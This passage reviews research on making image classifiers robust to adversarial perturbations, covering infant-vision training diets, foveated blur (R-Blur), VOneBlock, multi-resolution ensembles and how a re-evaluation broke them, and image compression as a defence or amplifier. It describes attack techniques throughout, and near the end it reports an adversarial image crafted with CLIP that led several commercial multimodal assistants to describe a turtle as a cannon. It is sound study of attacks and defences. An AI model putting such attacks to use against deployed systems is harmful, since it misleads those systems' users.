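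They conclude that the diet is a "competitive alternative" to adversarial training, and that the protection from adversarial training is largely specific to the attack used. The first conclusion is fair for someone who cares mainly about noise, weather and blur and has a limited computing budget. The diet saves less computing when the adversarial training it replaces uses fewer attack steps, so the saving would be smaller compared with one-step training.

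This goes too far as a claim about attackers. The white-box tests stopped at 0.001 for every network, including the one trained at 4/255, so that network only had to resist changes about one-sixteenth as large as those it had trained on. The networks were not compared at 4/255, where adversarial training should have its biggest advantage. The tests on which the adversarially trained networks did poorly used random noise, which their training objective doesn't cover.

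The comparison also gives some evidence on whether shape bias protects a network. The adversarially trained network in the shape test had a lower shape bias than any of the three DVD versions, yet adversarial training still gave good resistance to white-box attacks. Among the DVD versions, resistance rose with shape bias, from DVD-P to DVD-B to DVD-S. However, each version was trained only once, and the stronger versions also train on degraded images for longer, which could raise both shape bias and resistance without one causing the other.

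### Which of the three changes matters?

Lu and colleagues trained networks on every combination of the three changes, using DVD-B's settings. Contrast did most of the work:

| Changes used in training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity only | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast only | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

The single changes ranked similarly under attack and on damaged images. The contrast change protected best against both, although all three together did better still. The acuity and colour changes helped with motion blur, defocus and JPEG compression, but did little against noise or bad weather. Each network was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 41% and 73% is too big to dismiss. It counts against the idea that early blur is the useful part of infant vision.

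Their explanation is that the strong low-frequency patterns in a photograph carry the overall structure of an object, while weak ones carry mostly texture. Blur keeps both, but the contrast threshold keeps only the strong ones. This fits well with Ilyas and colleagues' argument that ordinary networks learn from faint patterns that an attacker can reverse. For a large part of training, the threshold deletes many of those patterns, so the network can't learn from them.

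One control experiment casts doubt on this account. Lu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a multiplier for each frequency, based on human sensitivity to it, and got similar shape bias and similar results under attack. Like blur, the multiplier treats bold and faint patterns at the same frequency alike. If it works about as well as the threshold, the results may not come from deleting the faint patterns. They could instead depend on how strongly the images are filtered, or for how long.

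The length of the simulated childhood is a plausible factor because contrast sensitivity matures slowly. It lasts for 150 of DVD-B's 300 training passes and all 300 of DVD-S's, whereas the Visual Acuity Curriculum uses only blurred images for a fifth of training. However, the diet does not penalise a network for using faint patterns once they return, which may be why its protection is measurable for perturbations of a quarter of a grey level but unproven for larger ones.

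### Does the order matter?

The schedule might work simply because it exposes the network to many kinds of degraded image. To test this, Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the values for acuity, contrast and colour, so that a network might train with a toddler's vision after an adult's. On average over three training runs, the shuffled networks based fewer choices on shape and more on texture than networks trained in the original order. The difference appeared after a simulated age of 20 months, about ten passes into training, and lasted until the end.

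This is a better control than most blur studies have, because it keeps the same mix of degraded images and changes only their order. But Lu and colleagues report only shape bias for the shuffled networks, not their accuracy on adversarial or damaged images. There is therefore some evidence that the developmental order increases shape bias, but none yet that the order itself helps networks resist attacks, since randomly mixing the same images might protect them just as well.

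### Has anyone repeated it?

No independent group seems to have published a replication of the diet or tested it at the standard budgets. Cai and colleagues did the closest work, but their infant-like training leaves out contrast, the most important factor in the DVD experiments, and they didn't test it under attack. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* also found that a progression of inputs modelled on infancy made networks process overall shape more as people do. That supports the result on shape but isn't evidence about robustness to attacks.

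The missing experiment is to run AutoAttack on DVD-B, the shuffled version, the ordinary network and the adversarially trained ones, at budgets rising from a quarter of a grey level to four grey levels. This would take fairly little work, since Lu and colleagues have released their code and attacking a finished network takes far less compute than training one. If DVD-B were still clearly more accurate than the ordinary network at one grey level, the diet would be worth combining with adversarial training. If the accuracy of both had fallen to nearly zero by then, the diet's effect on attacks would be real but too small to matter for anyone submitting an ordinary image file.

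## Does giving the classifier low-fidelity views at test time help?

Blur curricula and the developmental visual diet degrade images only during training, and the finished network then classifies sharp ones. Some defences also degrade every image at test time, before the classifier labels it. An attacker then needs a perturbation that still works after the system has blurred, shrunk or compressed the image.

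Suppose the two-pixel classifier, s = 4a − 3b, replaces both pixels with their average before classifying an image. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can then lower the score by only 0.03, instead of 0.21. A cleverer attack can't do better, because averaging destroys the information that the original attack used.

The classifier can't use that information either. With the old weights, its score is now just the average brightness, which is never negative, so it would label almost every image "cat". Retraining could move the threshold between the classes, but two pictures with the same average would still get the same label.

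Real defences remove only some of the detail, and many also add noise or rounding, which can mask the gradient. The tester therefore has to attack the whole system and average the gradient over any randomness (expectation over transformation).

### R-Blur: sharp in one place, blurred elsewhere

People see fine detail and full colour only near the point they are looking at, in less than 1% of their visual field. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, Shah, Kashaf and Raj (2023) imitate this with R-Blur, short for "retina blur". It processes every image around a chosen fixation point, both in training and at test time:

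1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125, or about 32 grey levels.
2. Calculate each pixel's distance from the fixation point, as the larger of its horizontal and vertical distances divided by the image width W. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pixel 56 columns to the right and 20 rows down has a distance of 0.25.
3. Convert the distance into two acuity values, one for colour vision and one for grey. Colour acuity is highest at the fixation point and falls with distance. Grey acuity rises with distance but never exceeds 0.12.
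4. Make a colour copy and a grey copy of the image, and blur each pixel with a width of σ = 0.05 × W × (1 − acuity).
5. Blend the two copies, weighting each by its acuity at that pixel.

With W at 224, an acuity of 0.5 gives a σ of 5.6 pixels, and the heaviest blur has a σ of about 10.9 pixels. If a distant pixel has a colour acuity of 0.03 and a grey acuity of 0.09, the result is one-quarter colour and three-quarters grey, so a red value of 200 and a grey value of 116 combine to give 137.

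During training, the fixation points are random. At test time, DeepGaze-III, a separate network that predicts where people look, picks five points one at a time. The system processes the image around each point and averages the logits.

### R-Blur under attack

Shah and colleagues attacked their networks with 25 steps of APGD, at several ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, and its last column averages over the budgets. R-Warp, an earlier method, imitates peripheral vision by sampling fewer pixels far from the fixation point. VOneBlock simulates the first stage of the visual cortex.

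| Network | Clean | Common corruptions | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 70.3% | 33.6% | 0.1% |
| R-Warp | 67.7% | 32.5% | 2.2% |
| VOneBlock | 68.7% | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 39.0% | 17.2% |
| Adversarial training | 61.3% | 34.2% | 43.5% |

R-Blur is the most robust of the three methods inspired by biology, but it lowers clean accuracy by almost ten points. Adversarial training lowers it slightly less and gives two and a half times the accuracy under attack, even though Shah and colleagues used the one-step version, which needs less compute. On common corruptions, however, R-Blur is about five points more accurate.

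The average also obscures how steeply R-Blur's accuracy falls as the attack budget grows. Accuracy was 35% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 (about half a grey level), 18% at 0.004 (about one grey level) and 2% at 0.008 (about two grey levels). The largest of these budgets is half the standard ImageNet budget.

R-Blur still seems to help robustness more than the developmental diet does. On ecoset, R-Blur kept 44% accuracy under perturbations of half a grey level, while the diet's balanced version, DVD-B, had 39% under perturbations of only a quarter of a grey level. The networks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

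Shah and colleagues tested their attack more thoroughly than is usual for a new defence. They fixed the noise pattern so that it couldn't interfere with the gradient, and increasing the attack from 25 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. AutoAttack lowered it by at most three points. Averaging ten gradients per step made no difference. They also tried ignoring R-Blur when computing the gradient, in case it was hiding the useful direction. That weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 52% instead of 19%, so the gradient through R-Blur does help the attacker.

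They also argue that R-Blur avoids gradient masking because its blur and colour changes are smooth and involve no randomness. That argument is weaker than their tests, because a differentiable defence can still mask gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a fully differentiable network placed in front of a frozen classifier, a combination that resisted gradient attacks because of severe masking.

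Shah and colleagues picked the fixation points using the unmodified image and kept them fixed during the attack, which favoured the defence. In use, DeepGaze-III would pick the points from the attacked image, so an attacker could try to influence them too. A developer can avoid this by using the four corners and the centre as fixation points, which worked equally well. Nobody seems to have published an independent adaptive attack on R-Blur.

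Randomised smoothing gives some support for R-Blur that doesn't depend on any attack. When each image was classified by a vote over 100,000 noisy copies, R-Blur's certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of about 0.5 and 1.0 was close to its accuracy under APGD. A network trained with noise alone did slightly better when the noise in the vote was as strong as the noise in training. When it was twice as strong, R-Blur was more than ten points ahead on ImageNet at a radius of about 1.0. But a developer who wanted certificates at that radius would normally train with the stronger noise.

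### Noise matters more than blur

Shah and colleagues removed the parts of R-Blur one at a time to find out which ones matter, and also tried simpler degradations. They used ten ecoset classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.008.

| Version | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full R-Blur | 89% | 44% |
| Without predicted fixation points | 88% | 45% |
| Without colour loss | 89% | 43% |
| One fixation point instead of five | 88% | 34% |
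| Without blur | 87% | 17% |
| Without noise | 90% | 11% |
| Uniform blur and noise | 85% | 36% |
| Noise only | 91% | 30% |
| Uniform blur only | 88% | 5% |

Noise contributes the most, and uniform blur does very little without it. The figures aren't fully consistent, since noise alone gives 30% but R-Blur without its blur gives only 17%. Varying the blur across the image seems to help, because R-Blur without noise beats uniform blur at similar clean accuracy.

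On full ImageNet, a network trained only with noise had 34% accuracy against attacks of half a grey level, compared with 35% for R-Blur. Against attacks of one grey level, it had 10%, compared with 18% for R-Blur. The other parts of R-Blur therefore add little accuracy against the smaller attacks and about eight percentage points against the larger ones.

In these tests, R-Blur adds the same noise pattern to every image, so a white-box attacker knows exactly what noise will be added. Most of the benefit of noise must therefore come from the weights the network learned while training on it, which complicates the case for low-fidelity views at test time.

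R-Blur takes about 1.1 times as long to train as an ordinary network. At test time, it is 3.3 times slower with five preset fixation points and 12.9 times slower when it has to predict the points. Shah and colleagues suggest that better fixation points could recover the lost clean accuracy. When they tried 49 points per image and counted an image as correct if any of them gave the right label, clean accuracy on ImageNet rose by about ten percentage points. This is an upper limit, because choosing which point to trust requires the correct label, which a real system wouldn't have.

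### VOneBlock at the standard budget

VOneBlock replaces a network's first layer with a model of V1, the first area of the brain's cortex to process images. According to *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), it has three parts: a fixed bank of Gabor filters, a stage that imitates two types of V1 cell, and random noise. A Gabor filter responds to stripes of a particular width and direction in a small part of the image. Its designers, Dapello and colleagues, took the mix of widths and directions from recordings of real neurons. The noise is also modelled on real neurons, whose responses vary more when they are stronger. If the variance equals the average response, a response of 4 varies by about 2 and one of 100 by about 10.

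Dapello and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks with this first layer could be as robust as adversarially trained ones. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, point out that those tests used attacks at one-sixteenth of the standard strength. They repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 at the full 8/255, using small networks with three convolutional layers:

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
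|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| Wavelets and noise (0.2) | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

VOneBlock's accuracy under PGD is slightly below the 10% that random guessing would give. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is much higher, even though AutoAttack should be at least as strong as PGD, probably because the noise in VOneBlock makes AutoAttack's gradients unreliable. AutoAttack is the stronger test for the adversarially trained network, which has no noise. Comparing only the AutoAttack results would make VOneBlock look slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network, but it is far less robust under PGD.

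Su and Kempe also replaced the simulated neurons with a wavelet transform, a standard way to split an image into patterns of different sizes. With equal noise on every output, the network kept 24.84% accuracy under PGD, more than with VOneBlock, but its clean accuracy fell to 46.12%. Without noise, it kept 0.04% under PGD. This modest effect therefore requires noise but not close imitation of monkey neurons. The wavelet network shows the same suspicious gap between its accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack, so a better attack might lower its accuracy further.

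### Several resolutions at once

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) took a different idea from human vision. A person's eyes constantly make small movements, so the brain gets many slightly different views of an object. Their defence gives the network several degraded views at once and combines predictions from different layers. This is the multi-resolution defence whose robustness AutoAttack badly overestimated.

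For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the system makes four copies of the image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds strong random noise to each copy, shifts the copy by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. It then enlarges the copies to the same size and stacks them, so the network gets 12 colour channels instead of three.

Shrinking the image removes fine perturbations because each pixel of the 4-pixel copy averages a block of 64 original pixels. If an attacker raises half of them by 8 grey levels and lowers the other half by 8, the average doesn't change. To affect this copy, the attacker has to shift most of the block's pixels in the same direction. But the full-size copy still contains the fine pattern, and the network can still rely on it.

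The second part of the defence uses a network's inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the output of each layer, and found that an attack on the final label barely affected the early and middle layers. In a picture of a dog that the network had labelled "car", those layers still contained evidence of a dog. They therefore combined predictions from many layers, using a rule called CrossMax:

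1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, use the third-highest score across the layers, or the median when combining separate networks of similar quality.

The rule stops one badly fooled layer from deciding the label. Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" scores of (5, 3), (4, 2) and (0, 20), and an attack has fooled only the last. The averages are 3 for "cat" and 8.3 for "dog", so a simple average gives the wrong answer. After the first subtraction, the scores are (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so the rule picks "cat".

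Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked resolutions only | 89.17% / 41.44% | 65.70% / 25.00% |
| With predictions from several layers | 87.14% / 53.12% | 65.71% / 46.29% |
| Three such networks combined | 90.20% / 71.88% | 67.71% / 48.16% |
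| Three combined, with brief adversarial training | 87.00% / 78.13% | 61.17% / 51.28% |

The records at the time were 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. If these results had held up, the defence without any adversarial training would have nearly matched the CIFAR-10 record and beaten the CIFAR-100 one. With one-step adversarial training added, it would have set records on both.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so chance could easily move them by four points. They also measure accuracy when the network classifies the finished adversarial images again. The accuracies recorded during the attacks were lower, for example 37.32% instead of 48.16% for the three combined CIFAR-100 networks. The noise differs each time, so an image that fooled the network once may get the right label on the next attempt.

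Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that large perturbations against their classifier looked meaningful, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like static. One attack changed a picture of a pear by up to 128 grey levels, drawing an edge down the middle and turning it into two apples. When they started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class, the result was a recognisable picture of that class. They proposed that if attacks on a model usually make sense to people, the model will also be robust.

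### How the re-evaluation broke it

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code. The larger networks behind the highest claims weren't public, so the researchers started from 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They plotted the loss around an image and found that it was full of spikes, but became much smoother when they switched off the randomness.

CrossMax also hid useful gradients. It takes each class's score from only one layer, so the gradient carries little information about the others. When the attacker changes that score enough, CrossMax takes the score from a different layer and the gradient changes abruptly. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their perturbations against a copy of the model that averaged the layers' scores, then tested them on the real defence.

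| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against the averaged copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two separate attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The last row includes an APGD attack by a second group, which was testing the defence independently. It starts with three times the allowed budget to find a promising direction, then shrinks the perturbation to the allowed size before it finishes. The results are averages over ten runs on 100 test images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sampling error can't explain a fall of 51 points on CIFAR-10.

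CrossMax had looked valuable in the original tests, where Fort and Lakshminarayanan measured 4% accuracy for ten separate networks at 4/255 without its second subtraction and 22% with it. They ran gradient attacks directly on the combined output, so some or all of that improvement may have been gradient masking.

### The bug in the first re-evaluation

The first version of the re-evaluation reported that the defence had almost no robustness, but its attack changed images by more than the allowed 8 grey levels. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and that each round measured the 8-level limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image.

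When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8 grey levels after one round, 15.8 after two, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160. One published example had clearly visible changes of 83 grey levels. Fort reported the error in December 2024. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged it within days and later published the corrected figures in the table.

Fort argues that the defence is still meaningfully robust. Under Fort's own properly limited attack, a stronger model that used all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That figure is preliminary, and Fort doesn't report strengthening the attack in stages, which lowered the public model's accuracy to 13.6%. Even if the figure held, it would be less than half of both the accuracy originally claimed and the record for adversarially trained models.

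Fort also showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the defence within the 8/255 limit. Given a short list of classes, most people agreed with the network's wrong labels, calling an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain. Bartoldson and colleagues had also found that some attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer clearly show their original class. But Fort's two chosen examples can't show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues printed a wider set of successful attacks, but only some of the perturbations made visual sense.

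### What survives of the multi-resolution idea

The interpretable images are real but are poor evidence of robustness. Many robust networks have gradients that look meaningful to people, but so did this one, which failed on most attacked images. The same had been true of ME-Net, the defence that deletes and reconstructs pixels. A gradient can point towards a recognisable dog when the attacker is allowed large changes, even though much smaller changes that don't look like anything still cause errors.

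Fort and Lakshminarayanan reversed the idea to make images. They built a perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 pixel to 224. With CLIP, this produced recognisable scenes from written descriptions without a separate image generator.

It also produced attacks that transferred to commercial models. One attack used only public versions of CLIP to alter a photograph of a sea turtle to match the words "a cannon", with changes of up to 30 grey levels. Among 2024 models, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus all described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. The changes are nearly four times the CIFAR-10 limit, so the test provides little evidence about small perturbations, but it does show that using several resolutions can help an attacker as well as a defender.

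### Compressing the image before classifying it

Image compression also discards detail that people hardly notice. JPEG splits an image into small blocks, measures the strength of different wave patterns in each, and rounds those strengths. If it rounds to multiples of 10, strengths of 43 and 44 both become 40, so a small perturbation can disappear. But raising 43 to 46 changes the result to 50, and an attacker who accounts for the rounding can aim for changes like that.

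Attackers can also get past JPEG by using a smooth approximation of its rounding. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether newer methods that compress and rebuild the image with neural networks do better. Some of these are trained to make the result look realistic. Such a method might discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and replace it with a plausible one, and this replacement can also cover up adversarial noise.

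They attacked the whole system on ImageNet in several ways, including through the gradients of the compression network itself, a second network trained to imitate it, and a less realistic version of the same compressor. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 behind each compressor under the strongest attack they tried on it.

| Compression | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
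| JPEG | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Hyperprior | 0.98% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| HiFiC, its realistic counterpart | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.30% | 8.60% | 4.10% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.50% | 21.18% | 7.98% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.68% | 12.20% | 2.90% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.00% | 21.10% | 6.40% |

JPEG gives almost no protection at 8/255, while the two best realistic compressors each keep about 21% accuracy without any change to the classifier. That is far more than R-Blur keeps at 2/255, but well below the 62% that the best adversarially trained ImageNet network keeps at 4/255.

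Räber and colleagues conclude that realism, not gradient masking, makes attacks harder. But most of their attacks used only ten steps of PGD, and PGD was the only attack they ran on MRIC. The multi-resolution defence kept a respectable accuracy until its testers used hundreds of steps. The 21% is therefore best read as the accuracy left after a first serious attack, and stronger attacks may lower it.

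### When compression helps the attacker

Compression protects a classifier only if it comes after the attack. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compressed each image before attacking it, then gave the result straight to the classifier. The perturbation never passed through the compressor, so the attacker didn't need the compressor's gradient.

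Their explanation is that compression brings an image closer to the decision boundary. For each of 100 correctly classified images, they sampled a grid of nearby images and compressed each one before classifying it. As the JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10, the classifier labelled fewer of these nearby images correctly, and the correct class's average lead over the others shrank, so a smaller perturbation could change the label.

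On CIFAR-100, the order of JPEG compression and the FGSM attack made a large difference. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 79.26% on clean images to 8.46% when FGSM came after compression. When FGSM came first, compression raised accuracy from 23.38% to 45.86%. But that attack did not account for the later compression, so 45.86% overstates the protection against an attacker who knows about it.

The evidence that compression amplifies attacks is weaker than the headline results suggest. Evans and colleagues say that they kept the budgets identical, but their default settings list an FGSM budget of 0.01 for ordinary images and 0.02 for compressed ones. The default PGD attack also had a larger budget and twice as many steps on compressed images. A separate test on the same CIFAR-100 network does use equal budgets:

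| Budget | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM | PGD | JPEG, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.10% | 38.20% | 28.50% | 22.10% |
| 0.04 | 22.80% | 19.50% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 0.06 | 10.03% | 8.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 0.08 | 4.50% | 3.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Compression still makes the attacks more damaging, but by at most 6.4 points. Evans and colleagues write that the gap grows with the budget, but in these figures it shrinks. Some of the gap may come from compression lowering accuracy even without an attack. On ImageNet, strong JPEG compression alone reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.10% to 66.29%.

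JPEG compression also lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack. On CIFAR-100, with perturbations of up to 8/255, one of the strongest had 41.24% accuracy under PGD without compression and 36.74% when the images were compressed first.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the attacker can alter the image before or after it is compressed. Someone who can alter a stored file after a service has compressed it gets the small advantage that Evans and colleagues measured. Someone who uploads a picture to a service that then compresses it has to design a perturbation that survives the compression.
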